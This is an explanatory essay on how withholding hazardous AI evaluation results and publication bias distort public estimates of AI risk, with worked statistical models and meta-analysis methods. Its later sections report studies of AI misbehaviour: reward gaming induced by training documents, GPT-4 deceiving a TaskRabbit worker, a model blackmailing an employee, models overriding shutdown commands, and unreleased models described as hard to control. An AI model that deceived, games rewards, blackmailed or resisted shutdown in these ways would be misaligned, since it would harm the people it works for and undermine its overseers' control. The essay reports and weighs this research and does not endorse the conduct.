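# How withholding dangerous results skews the public evidence on AI risk

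## What is withheld from AI risk research, and why

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) do not publish everything they find. An AI company that tests whether its model could help someone make a chemical weapon may publish the model's score but keep the questions private, and a government laboratory may publish nothing. They often have good reason to withhold findings, since research on how AI can cause harm may also help someone who wants to cause it. But legislators, forecasters and outside scientists have to judge the risk from what is public. If the withheld findings are more alarming than the published ones, these groups will underestimate the risk.

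Much of the evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do, or help with, something seriously harmful. In an uplift trial, one group of people attempts a task with the AI system and another attempts it with, say, only an internet connection. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift. Developers usually report such results in a system card (also called a model report), the document they publish on a model's abilities and safety tests. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting the chemical and biological tests. They noted that companies cite the results to support important claims about how risky a model is, yet many reports do not properly explain how the company ran the tests or how the results influenced its judgement.

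### Information hazards and the case for silence

The underlying problem is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, even when it is harmful.

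Three of Bostrom's subtypes matter here. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of a fission bomb, or proof that somebody has built one, may be enough to guide a well-prepared team. An attention hazard can arise even from facts that are already published. A would-be attacker has to search through countless ways to do harm, and experts who publicly worry about one of them shorten the search.

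The case for withholding rests mainly on idea and attention hazards, because they remain after redaction (removing marked passages from an otherwise public document). Suppose a laboratory finds that a certain model helps untrained people complete a step in weapons work that used to stop them. Even if the laboratory deleted every protocol from the paper, the title alone would still tell an attacker which model to use and for what.

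Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a 2023 review for AI laboratories, that disclosure is also irreversible. A laboratory that withholds a finding can still publish it later. So when it is unclear how dangerous a finding is, waiting looks like the safer choice.

Another reason given for withholding is the unilateralist's curse. If several groups hold the same finding and any one can release it alone, the least worried group decides whether it comes out. Suppose ten groups hold a dangerous finding, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of misjudging it as harmless and publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A group that knows this has a reason to stay silent even when its own assessment slightly favours publishing.

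Publishing a flaw may also do little good, because often only a few people can repair it and the discoverer can tell them privately. In its reading notes on information hazards, Nonlinear, an incubator for projects aimed at the long-term future, cites a similar norm in computer security that nobody publicises a vulnerability until there is a fix. The law can also prevent publication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the evidence, researchers who run or publish a study of AI assistance in weapons development may unintentionally breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. They often test harmless substitute tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

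Bostrom set out several serious objections to secrecy. Restrictions on information have often served special interests. People with access to secrets gain status from them, a point Bostrom takes from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, and outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders say secrecy is needed. Wasil and colleagues concede that closed laboratories may lose the help of outside researchers who would have found flaws in their systems.

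Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. A careful organisation will therefore prefer to withhold results without leaving a visible gap, which means readers cannot allow for what is missing.

### Four levels of withholding

Withholding means keeping a result, or part of it, out of the public record on purpose. An organisation can do this at four levels:

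1. The existence of the study. Outsiders never learn that anyone ran it.
2. The headline result. Outsiders know about the study but do not know what it found.
3. The methods. The result is public, while the test questions, prompting techniques or scoring rules stay private.
4. The operational details. Outsiders get the result and the general method, minus whatever would let them repeat the dangerous part, such as a working attack prompt or a laboratory protocol.

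Operational details are mostly data hazards. Fear of misuse can justify withholding a headline finding, or a whole study, only if it poses an idea hazard or an attention hazard.

Withholding research skews an estimate of risk when the numerical result itself is withheld. Suppose ten uplift trials on the same task find that AI help raises the success rate by 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percentage points. The average is 12 and the highest is 40. If all ten papers leave out their methods and operational details, readers have less reason to trust the results, but the average and the maximum stay the same. If the two most alarming trials are withheld instead, the public average drops to 6.25 and the highest public result to 20.

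Withholding a study's result does less damage than hiding that the study took place. Suppose ten trials measured uplift in percentage points, and only eight results are public. A reader who knows about all ten trials has a known denominator, meaning a full list of the studies begun, against which to count the published ones. This reader can also work out the worst possible average. Uplift cannot exceed 100 points, so if the eight published results add up to 50, the average is at most (50 + 100 + 100)/10, or 25 points. If the other two trials are secret, the reader sees what looks like a complete set of eight results and has no reason to adjust anything.

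Withholding methods also skews the evidence, though less directly. McCaslin and colleagues observe that readers may then be unable to tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak attempt to elicit its capabilities. Some reports cover only tests with a model's safeguards on, which makes the model look safer than it would be once someone bypasses them. Methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda. If they are withheld, evaluators who lack the best methods will tend to get lower scores and publish them in good faith.

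Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, bases a proposal on the difference between evidence about a danger and the means of producing that danger. Navaie points out that drug companies publish trial protocols and data on adverse events, but not how to synthesise the drug. No level of Navaie's disclosure ladder allows a study to be kept secret. Even at the most restrictive level, a research team announces that it is withholding something and why, then releases the material once the danger has eased. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out a range of what companies could tell outside evaluators, from yes-or-no assurances about internal tests to full transcripts, which might contain hazardous information.

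Practice is looser than either scheme. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers and evaluators report chemical and biological results in varying detail and withhold some entirely as too sensitive. Data on how states use AI are often classified. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had jointly funded an uplift trial whose results were still unreported when the review came out in February 2026. The public knew about the trial but not its main result, and could not tell whether the lack of reporting had anything to do with hazard.

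### Motives

Fear of misuse is the more respectable reason for withholding results, and OpenAI gave it for releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and they tend to mention the two reasons together. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes one company's promise to publish its evaluations while taking care to minimise information hazards and protect commercially sensitive information. The reviewers wanted more detailed redaction criteria, set in advance, to leave less to discretion.

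Public relations is harder to document as a reason for withholding results, because no company lists it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that the companies best placed to see the risks of deployed systems have economic and reputational incentives to underplay them. Such incentives also come up in testimony about unpublished company research. They found that only 4% of papers from five leading AI companies dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. But the share was only 6% at six universities, which have no such products to protect, so reputation cannot be the whole explanation. Another reason is that outside researchers lack the data.

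Other results stay private because the analysis is unfinished, or because the people who could write them up have moved on to the next model. McCaslin and colleagues describe in-house teams and external evaluators working under intense time pressure to meet commercial release schedules. Studies that nobody found time to write up belong to the file drawer, the body of completed but unpublished studies, and are not withheld in the strict sense because nobody chose to hide them.

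One reason to withhold results, specific to AI, is that models learn from public text, so an article about how an AI system might misbehave could teach a later system to do it. An Anthropic team tested this in early 2025 by training models on synthetic documents claiming that Claude, the company's own model, often games the measure that scores its work. The documents gave no worked examples, yet the largest model in the experiment then gamed its tasks about twice as often as before. This is weaker support for withholding research than it seems, because the larger set of documents ran to about 112 million words, far more than a few authors could publish on any one threat, and Anthropic's standard later training cancelled the increase.

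A company can have several motives for redacting the same report. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's measures to stop its models from helping people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The public version is redacted. According to a note at the front, the internal version also contains trade secrets, material that could help an attacker, and early analyses that the company was still refining.

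These reasons have different implications for a risk estimate. A passage that would help an attacker is probably evidence of greater danger, a trade secret may be unrelated to danger, and an unfinished analysis could eventually raise or lower the estimate. Because the note does not give the reason for each omission, a reader cannot tell how much of the missing material is alarming and how much is only valuable to a competitor. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, similarly lets developers redact their transparency documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to a summary by the law firm ZwillGen. Navaie worries that in arrangements like these, the exception for information hazards becomes "a cover for selective opacity" unless somebody has to document each use and answer for it.

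### Publication bias from both ends

Ordinary publication bias is a separate distortion that makes effects look bigger than they are. Journals prefer studies that find an effect because they are more interesting, researchers finish those studies first, and null results go unpublished. This bias probably affects AI safety research too. In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend), and only one met the marker for complete reporting. With ten papers and a single coder, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

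Hazard-based withholding removes results from the opposite end of the range to ordinary publication bias. The publication rule is the probability that a result becomes public, given what it shows. This probability rises with the size of the effect under ordinary publication bias, but falls with the danger of the finding under hazard-based withholding, because the owner of a more dangerous finding has a stronger reason to keep it private. If no results above a certain level of danger are ever published, the public evidence is truncated at that level.

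The ten imaginary trials show how the two distortions combine:

| What is missing from public view | Trials visible | Average uplift (points) | Highest uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 12 | 40 |
| The three null results | 7 | 17.1 | 40 |
| The two most alarming results | 8 | 6.25 | 20 |
| Both groups | 5 | 10 | 20 |

With both groups missing, the average is nearly right and the highest visible result is half the real one. The errors won't necessarily cancel this well. If only the null results and the 40-point trial were missing, the public average would be 13.3, which is too high. AI research may also lose fewer null results than other fields do, because a trial that finds no uplift is good news for the company that built the model and is therefore more likely to be published.

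Public evidence would still somewhat understate the most serious risks even if every laboratory published everything. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risk. Withholding results adds a second error that is easy to confuse with the first.

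Nonlinear's notes include a blunt inference from a discussion of biotechnology: "the situation is probably worse than you think because of the infohazard problem". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more reserved. It notes that some chemical and biological results are missing and that most tests examine one tool at a time, and concludes that these evaluations could underestimate or overestimate the risk. Part of the disagreement comes from treating "the risk" as a single quantity, when the same missing results can barely change the apparent average risk but halve the apparent worst case. Whether the public record understates the average risk and whether it understates the worst case are therefore separate questions.

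## When missing results make risk look smaller or larger

With only ten trials, the public average depends heavily on which ones happen to be missing. A simple statistical model removes this luck. Given a rule for what laboratories publish, we can calculate how far the public average is from the true one and when the error changes direction.

### One hazard line

Let X be the amount by which an AI system raises some dangerous ability, as measured in one study. Zero means the system made no difference, and a negative number means people did worse with it. Suppose the results of all completed studies follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with true average μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the results spread around μ. Suppose also that laboratories publish every result up to a level c, the hazard line, and withhold everything above it.

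The first step is to express the hazard line as a distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations: a = (c − μ)/σ. Now take a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(a) is the share of its area to the left of a, which is also the share of studies that laboratories publish. φ(a) is the height of the curve at a. The slope of the curve at any point z is −zφ(z), so adding up zφ(z) over all values below a gives −φ(a). Dividing by the share published gives the average of the visible part, −φ(a)/Φ(a). On the original scale this becomes:

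published mean = μ − σφ(a)/Φ(a)

Since σ, φ(a) and Φ(a) are all positive, the published mean is always below the true one.

If μ = 0.5, σ = 1 and c = 1.5, then a = 1, φ(1) is about 0.242 and Φ(1) is about 0.841. Laboratories withhold about 16% of results, and the published mean is 0.5 − 0.242/0.841, or about 0.21, which is less than half the true mean of 0.5. The drop is this large because the withheld results average about 2.03, far above the rest.

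Real withholding is less complete than this. If laboratories published a random half of the results above the line, the public average would be 0.37, and readers would still see some of the most alarming results. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) gives a more general treatment that covers such cases. It defines p(x) as the probability that a study with result x is published, so the published record is the full record with each result weighted by p(x). Multiplying every p(x) by the same constant does not change the distribution of published results, so a laboratory that published one result in ten, chosen at random, would be very secretive but would not bias the average.

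Their set-up implies that the error in the public average equals the covariance between how dangerous a result is, X, and its chance of publication, p(X), divided by the overall share of studies published. For any publication rule, the public average is too low exactly when this covariance is negative, meaning that more dangerous results tend to have a lower chance of publication.

### Adding the dull results

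Null results are hard to publish in most fields. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, used language models to extract data from about 100,000 political science articles. Fewer than 2% of the articles that relied on statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts, and over 90% highlighted significant ones. Publication rates can't be calculated from these figures, because nobody knows how many null results went unpublished. Andrews and Kasy compared published experiments in economics and psychology with later replications, and estimated that statistically significant results were over 30 times more likely to be published than insignificant ones.

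Suppose, then, that results below zero also go unpublished, because they are dull. Only results between 0 and 1.5 now appear, which is 53% of the total. The lower cut-off is b = (0 − μ)/σ = −0.5, and the formula gains a second term:

published mean = μ + σ[φ(b) − φ(a)]/[Φ(a) − Φ(b)]

With the same numbers as before, the public average is 0.5 + (0.352 − 0.242)/(0.841 − 0.309), or 0.71. It has gone from far too low to too high, and the most dangerous results are still missing.

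A reader worried about extreme outcomes might fit a bell curve to the published results and use it to estimate the chance of a result above 2. The last column of the table shows that estimate.

| Results missing | Published mean | Published standard deviation | Estimated chance of a result above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 6.7% |
| Above 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.2% |
| Below 0 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 7.8% |
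| Both | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.09% |

With both groups missing, the estimate is about 70 times too low, even though the average is too high. Dropping the dull results raises the average but also narrows the visible spread, which a reader would use to estimate the extremes. A literature can therefore overstate the average danger while badly understating the worst case. With thousands of studies, a careful statistician would notice that the published results stop abruptly at 0 and 1.5, but with only a dozen, the cutoffs may not be visible.

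The cut-off closer to the true mean has the larger effect on the public average. Here the dull line is half a standard deviation below the mean and the hazard line is one standard deviation above it, so the public average is too high. If laboratories lowered the hazard line to 0.8, the public average would be 0.41, which is too low again.

The overstatement also depends on how many of the dull results go unpublished. If more than about 31% of the below-zero results were published, the public average would drop back below the truth. That could easily happen in AI, where a null result is good news for the developer. Other fields may favour null results too. In studies of mass deworming and children's weight, Andrews and Kasy found that results without a significant effect seemed more likely to enter the published analysis, although the data were too noisy to rule out no selection. Navaie, however,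 describes weak incentives to reward negative results as typical of mainstream AI research. Nobody has measured how strongly dull results are filtered out of the public evidence on AI risk, so the 0.71 is an illustration and not an estimate.

The worst-case column can overstate the hidden risk, because a rule that withholds high results also catches some studies that came out high by chance. The spread σ includes both real differences between AI systems and measurement error. If every system had the same true effect of 0.5, the spread would be all noise, the withheld results would be flukes, and there would be no hidden worst case. If half of the variance were noise, a withheld result of 2 would correspond on average to a true effect of 1.25.

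Outsiders often lack the information to tell these cases apart. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM reporting standard to the system cards of three models, which all reported results on versions of the same virology test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included confidence intervals, which show how much of a score could be chance, but had no human expert scores for comparison. The reports on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 left out confidence intervals.

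### A hazard line that moves

So far the model describes a single moment. As AI systems improve, the true average μ rises, and the hazard line c may fall. For instance, a laboratory might decide that even a moderate result is too useful to an attacker once the AI system it concerns is cheap and widely available. The next table leaves out the dull filter and keeps σ at 1.

| True average | Published average, line fixed at 1.5 | Position of a falling line | Published average, falling line | Share withheld, falling line |
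|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 1.50 | 0.21 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 0.49 | 1.25 | 0.35 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 69% |
| 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 89% |

Even a fixed line hides more than half of the growth. With a falling line, the published average rises a little, levels off and then declines, while the true average quadruples. A forecaster who extrapolated from the public record would conclude that progress had stalled. The only warning would be the shrinking number of published studies, and only someone who knows how many studies laboratories began could see it.

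Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people in and around the companies are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models (the most capable ones) and use them only internally. If the companies withhold their best models, they may also withhold the system cards that report those models' test results. The public record would then describe a weaker class of system.

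A company can withhold a model without flattening the public trend in capabilities, provided that somebody publishes the model's scores. This happened in cybersecurity, at least up to mid-2026. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. But the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model and published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. If anything, the public trend became steeper. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview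 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even that faster trend.

### Missing details and alarming headlines

When laboratories withhold only methods or operational details, the mean of the published results doesn't change, but mistakes last longer because outsiders cannot repeat the work or see where it went wrong. Few outsiders may be checking anyway. None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack test of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%.

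Mistakes can also make a withheld finding look worse than it is. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (quoted in Murdock and Koepsell, 2014, *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*). A US advisory board recommended that journals remove key details from his paper and a similar one before publication.

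Until the papers were published, other scientists had to rely on second-hand accounts. *A Plea for Caution*, a commentary, described Fouchier's strain as highly efficient at killing the infected animals. In February 2012 Fouchier gave a different account, according to *With new data, NSABB may revisit H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. He said the virus was lethal when researchers put high doses directly into the ferrets' lungs, but not highly lethal when it spread by coughing and sneezing. The board then reversed its advice and backed full publication, partly because of this clarification. Murdock and Koepsell also mention classified security information and a new federal policy on risky research as reasons.

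An announcement that something is too dangerous to publish gives outsiders some information. Andrews and Kasy call this censoring rather than truncation, because outsiders know that a study exists but not what it found. In the one-line example, suppose readers know that 16% of results are missing and that all of them are above 1.5. The true average must then be at least 0.84 × 0.21 + 0.16 × 1.5, or about 0.42. That is still below the true average of 0.50, but much closer to it than the published average of 0.21.

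This works only if the announcements are reliable. A company may describe an ordinary result as dangerous out of caution, or because a frighteningly powerful product attracts customers and investors. If half of the announcements concerned ordinary results, the hidden results behind them would average about 1.12 instead of 2.03, and a reader who believed every announcement would overestimate the danger.

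*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, checked one of these announcements against the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. These benchmarks mostly measure exploit development, the ability to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, so Anthropic's alarm about that ability was justified.

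The evidence on finding new flaws was more ambiguous. In May 2026, serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

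Part of the scepticism about Mythos Preview came from confusion between two versions. Some public comparisons used an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had a much stronger one. Epoch AI could clear up the confusion because both versions had public scores. The claims in Mills's article are harder to check because it gives no test results. Its sources describe the newest internal models as difficult or impossible to control in tests, but a reader can't tell whether these models are slightly or vastly beyond the public ones.

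### The argument that alarming results are over-published

Withholding makes the average danger look too small only if laboratories withhold the results themselves and not only the details, dangerous results are on balance less likely to be published than harmless ones, and readers treat the visible studies as the full set. Weaker conditions are enough to make the worst case look too small: the results showing the greatest danger are missing, they reflect real differences between systems, and readers do not allow for their absence.

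The second condition is open to challenge, because frightening demonstrations of AI misbehaviour seem to be the easiest results to publicise. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI Security Institute, makes this argument best. It compares research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

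Researchers who taught apes to sign wanted to believe that apes could learn language, and they collected striking anecdotes. For example, the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Nobody counted how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

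Summerfield and colleagues find similar habits in work on scheming. In one of the best-known examples, from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4, the model deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a test meant to block bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In an experiment where a model blackmailed an employee, the researchers had written the scenario to rule out other ways of reaching the goal. Some models overrode a shutdown command while working through a set of maths problems. Summerfield and colleagues argue that a model given conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend might waver in the same way, and nobody would see that as a threat to humanity.

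Summerfield and colleagues also note that a small, close-knit group of people who already worry about advanced AI wrote most of these papers, and that the press reports them with references to science fiction. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies had been through formal peer review. In the model's terms, p(x) rises steeply with how alarming a result is.

Sometimes the selection is explicit. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) describes a Palisade Research contest that offered prizes for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. The first criterion was "viral potential". The contest drew 295 submissions, and nine won prizes. If submissions varied along a bell curve in how alarming they were and the organisers picked the nine most alarming, the winners would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the typical entry. Contestants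 could also refine their entries until they met the criteria, which Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge is different from finding unprompted misbehaviour in ordinary use. They released the dataset of submissions, so anyone can see what the winners were picked from.

*Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) cites a finding by the economists Frankel and Kasy that journals should publish the most surprising results if researchers' incentives play no role. But when researchers can manipulate their studies, it is better to publish some unsurprising results too. A contest with a prize for virality gives entrants a strong incentive to manipulate their studies.

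The argument is persuasive for scheming and similar behaviour. Almost anyone with access to a model can search through hundreds of scenarios and publish the worst one, and the hazard line usually doesn't prevent this because an account of a chatbot blackmailing someone is of little use to an attacker. The public record from such experiments therefore probably overstates how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary use. But these demonstrations don't make up for missing results on pathogens or chemical weapons, where the hazard line does apply. A reader who treats the two kinds of evidence alike could worry too much about scheming and too little about these weapons and pathogens.

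Publishing mainly alarming results also distorts estimates of how often models misbehave more than estimates of the worst they can do. If a model really did something dangerous once in a thousand attempts, it can do it, even if the published transcript is unrepresentative. Summerfield and colleagues would answer that many demonstrations only show models following instructions or playing a role, and so are weak evidence even about the worst models can do. They do not claim that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future models. The objection that misbehaviour appears only in contrived experiments is somewhat weaker now than when they wrote in July 2025, because Mills reports that unreleased models have since been responsible for real security incidents, including a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

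## Statistical methods for estimating unpublished results

Statisticians have several methods for estimating what a set of published studies leaves out. Almost all assume that the missing results are weak or null. If AI laboratories are withholding their largest results instead, some of these methods produce no estimate and others adjust in the wrong direction. A few still work if the user reverses the assumed direction of the bias.

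### Fail-safe numbers

Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, described an extreme possibility in which journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by luck and file drawers hold the other 95%. Rosenthal's test calculates the fail-safe N, the number of null results the drawers would have to contain before a published finding stopped being statistically significant.

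The calculation starts with each study's Z, which is its result divided by its standard error (a measure of how far chance could have moved the result). Adding up the Z values of k studies and dividing by √k gives a Z for the whole set, and anything above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Now add N hidden studies whose Z values average zero. The sum stays the same while the divisor grows to √(k + N), so the combined Z falls. It reaches 1.645 when:

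N = (ΣZ)²/2.706 − k

If ten studies each have a Z of 1, none is significant alone, but together they have a Z of 10/√10, or 3.16. Their fail-safe N is 100/2.706 − 10, or about 27, where 2.706 is 1.645 squared. Rosenthal considered a finding fairly safe if N exceeded 5k + 10, which is 60 for ten studies, so this finding would not qualify.

The fail-safe N is also imprecise. *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos, 2014) gives a formula for how much it varies by chance. If the ten Z values averaged 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error would be about 24, nearly as large as the estimate.

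The assumption that hidden studies average zero is wrong even for ordinary publication bias. If journals publish only the significant results, the highest values are missing from the unpublished ones, which therefore average less than zero when there is no real effect. Fragkos and colleagues describe a correction by Iyengar and Greenhouse, which uses the same formula for a truncated bell curve that gave the published mean under a hazard line. With this correction, the hidden Z values average −φ(1.645)/Φ(1.645), or about −0.11, and about 16 hidden studies are enough to overturn the finding instead of 27.

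Withheld dangerous results break the assumption completely. Someone reading reassuring AI evaluations doesn't need to know how many null results would make a danger disappear. The useful number is how many alarming results would make one appear. A version by Orwin can answer this because it uses effect sizes instead of significance. As the manual Meta-Essentials' *Failsafe-N tests* explains, the user chooses both the average that would change the conclusion (the target) and the average of the hidden studies. With the target above the published average, the formula is:

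N = k × (target − published average)/(hidden average − target)

Suppose ten published results average 0.2, the hidden results average 1.5, and a reader would start to worry if the overall average reached 0.5. Then N, the number of hidden results needed to reach that average, is 10 × 0.3/1.0, or 3. With those three included, the average of all thirteen is (2 + 4.5)/13, or 0.5. If the hidden results averaged only 0.6, N would be 30.

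Standard software may not allow hidden studies to have a nonzero average. In metafor, a widely used statistics package, hidden studies always average zero, and the fail-safe N is zero whenever the published average is already below the target, according to the manual page *Fail-Safe N Analysis (File Drawer Analysis)*. A careless user could read that zero as a sign of danger or of safety, but it means only that no hidden studies are needed to bring the average down to the target. According to the same page, a fail-safe N is not an estimate of how many studies are missing. A fail-safe N of three is small, but somebody still has to judge whether laboratories are likely to hold three such results.

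### Funnel plots and p-curve

Researchers use funnel plots to look for signs of missing studies. A funnel plot shows each published study's effect against its precision, with the most precise studies at the top. Chance affects small studies more, so their results scatter widely at the bottom, and the points should form a symmetrical upside-down funnel. If small studies with weak results have gone unpublished, there is a gap at the bottom on one side. Egger's test fits a line through the points to check whether effects change with the standard error. Trim-and-fill removes the most extreme small studies from the crowded side until the rest look symmetrical, finds the centre, then restores the removed studies and adds an imaginary mirror image of each on the other side.

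*Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses* (Sterne, Sutton and colleagues, 2011) advises against testing for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, or when all the studies are of similar size. It also points out that asymmetry can have causes other than unpublished results. For example, small medical trials may recruit sicker patients, who benefit more from the treatment.

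Sterne and colleagues give two rules that are sensible in medicine but fail when laboratories withhold dangerous results. They attribute a gap among highly significant results to something other than reporting bias, and they say publication bias can probably be excluded if small studies show weaker effects than large ones.

Suppose every study measures the same true effect of 0.5, and laboratories withhold results above 1.5. Among small studies with a standard error of 1, 16% exceed that threshold by chance and are withheld, so the published ones average 0.21. Large studies with a standard error of 0.25 almost never exceed it, and the published ones average 0.50. Because the small studies show the weaker effect, the usual test for stronger effects in small studies would not detect the missing results.

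A reader who knew about the hazard line could reverse the rule and treat weak results from small studies as a sign that dangerous results were withheld. But the reversed test works best when the withheld results reveal little real danger. In this example they were all flukes, because every system had the same true effect. Suppose instead that the true effects vary between AI systems with a standard deviation of 1, and that studies measure them with a standard error of either 0.1 or 0.3. The hazard line then removes results because the systems are dangerous. The published averages are 0.21 for the more precise studies and 0.18 for the less precise ones, a difference too small for any test to detect in a dozen studies.

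Trim-and-fill has the same weakness. Another is that it can add hypothetical high results only by mirroring published low ones. If the lowest published uplift is 5 points below the centre, the method can't add a result 30 points above it.

Many AI evaluations also report percentages, which distort a funnel plot even when no results are missing. *Efficacy and safety of nab-paclitaxel*, a review of trials of a cancer drug, explains that the variance of a proportion shrinks as the proportion nears 0 or 1. High scores therefore look more precise than middling ones on a test of the same length. On 100 questions, a model that scores 50% has a standard error of 5 points, and one that scores 95% has a standard error of about 2.

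The p-curve method uses only significant results, so missing null results don't affect it. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Significant p-values cluster near zero when there is a real effect and spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 when there is none. According to Replication Index's *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?*, the method tests whether all the significant results could be false positives.

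Withholding large results can make a real danger look much like a run of false alarms. Suppose a set of equal-sized trials each has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and laboratories withhold every result with a p-value below 0.01. About three-quarters of the significant results disappear, and the rest have an average p-value of about 0.024. The method assumes that nobody has withheld any significant results, and under that assumption the average would be almost the same, 0.025, if there were no effect.

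### Selection models

Analysts use a selection model to estimate how a study's result affects its chance of being published. They assume a shape for the distribution of true effects, usually a bell curve, and a simple publication rule, such as one chance of publication for statistically significant results and another for the rest. A computer then searches for the values that best fit the published studies. The statistician Larry Hedges developed an influential version in 1992.

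Andrews and Kasy showed two ways to estimate the rule without choosing its form in advance. One uses replications. Suppose researchers repeat every published study in a field and report every result. Without selective publication, a high result followed by a low one should be as common as a low result followed by a high one. If there are 10 pairs of the first kind and 30 of the second, high results were only a third as likely to be published as low ones.

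The other method uses only the published studies, without replications. If publication didn't depend on the results, less precise studies would show the same pattern of results as precise ones, with more noise. Departures from this pattern show which results are more likely to be published. This works only if the true effect is unrelated to a study's precision. Andrews and Kasy could try both methods in experimental economics and psychology, and got similar answers. For minimum wages there were no replications, so they used only this one. They estimated that studies finding a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as studies finding no significant effect.

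Both approaches could, in principle, detect that laboratories publish alarming results less often than reassuring ones, but only if laboratories publish some of the alarming ones. An analyst who knows that laboratories publish a third of the results above the hazard line can count each published result three times. This correction fails if laboratories publish none of those results.

In the earlier example of a hazard line at 1.5, the published results average 0.21. If the full set follows a bell curve, the hidden 16% average about 2 and the true mean is 0.5. But the hidden results could equally average 6, which would make the true mean about 1.1. It is also possible that no system scores above 1.5, in which case nothing is hidden and the true mean is 0.21. The published results are identical in all three cases, so choosing between them requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.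 Replications would not help much, because a laboratory that withheld a dangerous result would probably withhold a successful repeat of it.

Assuming a shape for the distribution of results is risky. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who writes the Replication Index blog, describes how a bell curve can predict many studies with effects in the wrong direction that never appear in the data. The analyst then has to decide whether somebody suppressed those studies or the assumption wrongly predicted them. The same problem could occur with high scores in AI research. A test with a maximum score cuts off the upper tail even if nobody withholds results, and an analyst using a selection model could mistake the missing tail for withheld results.

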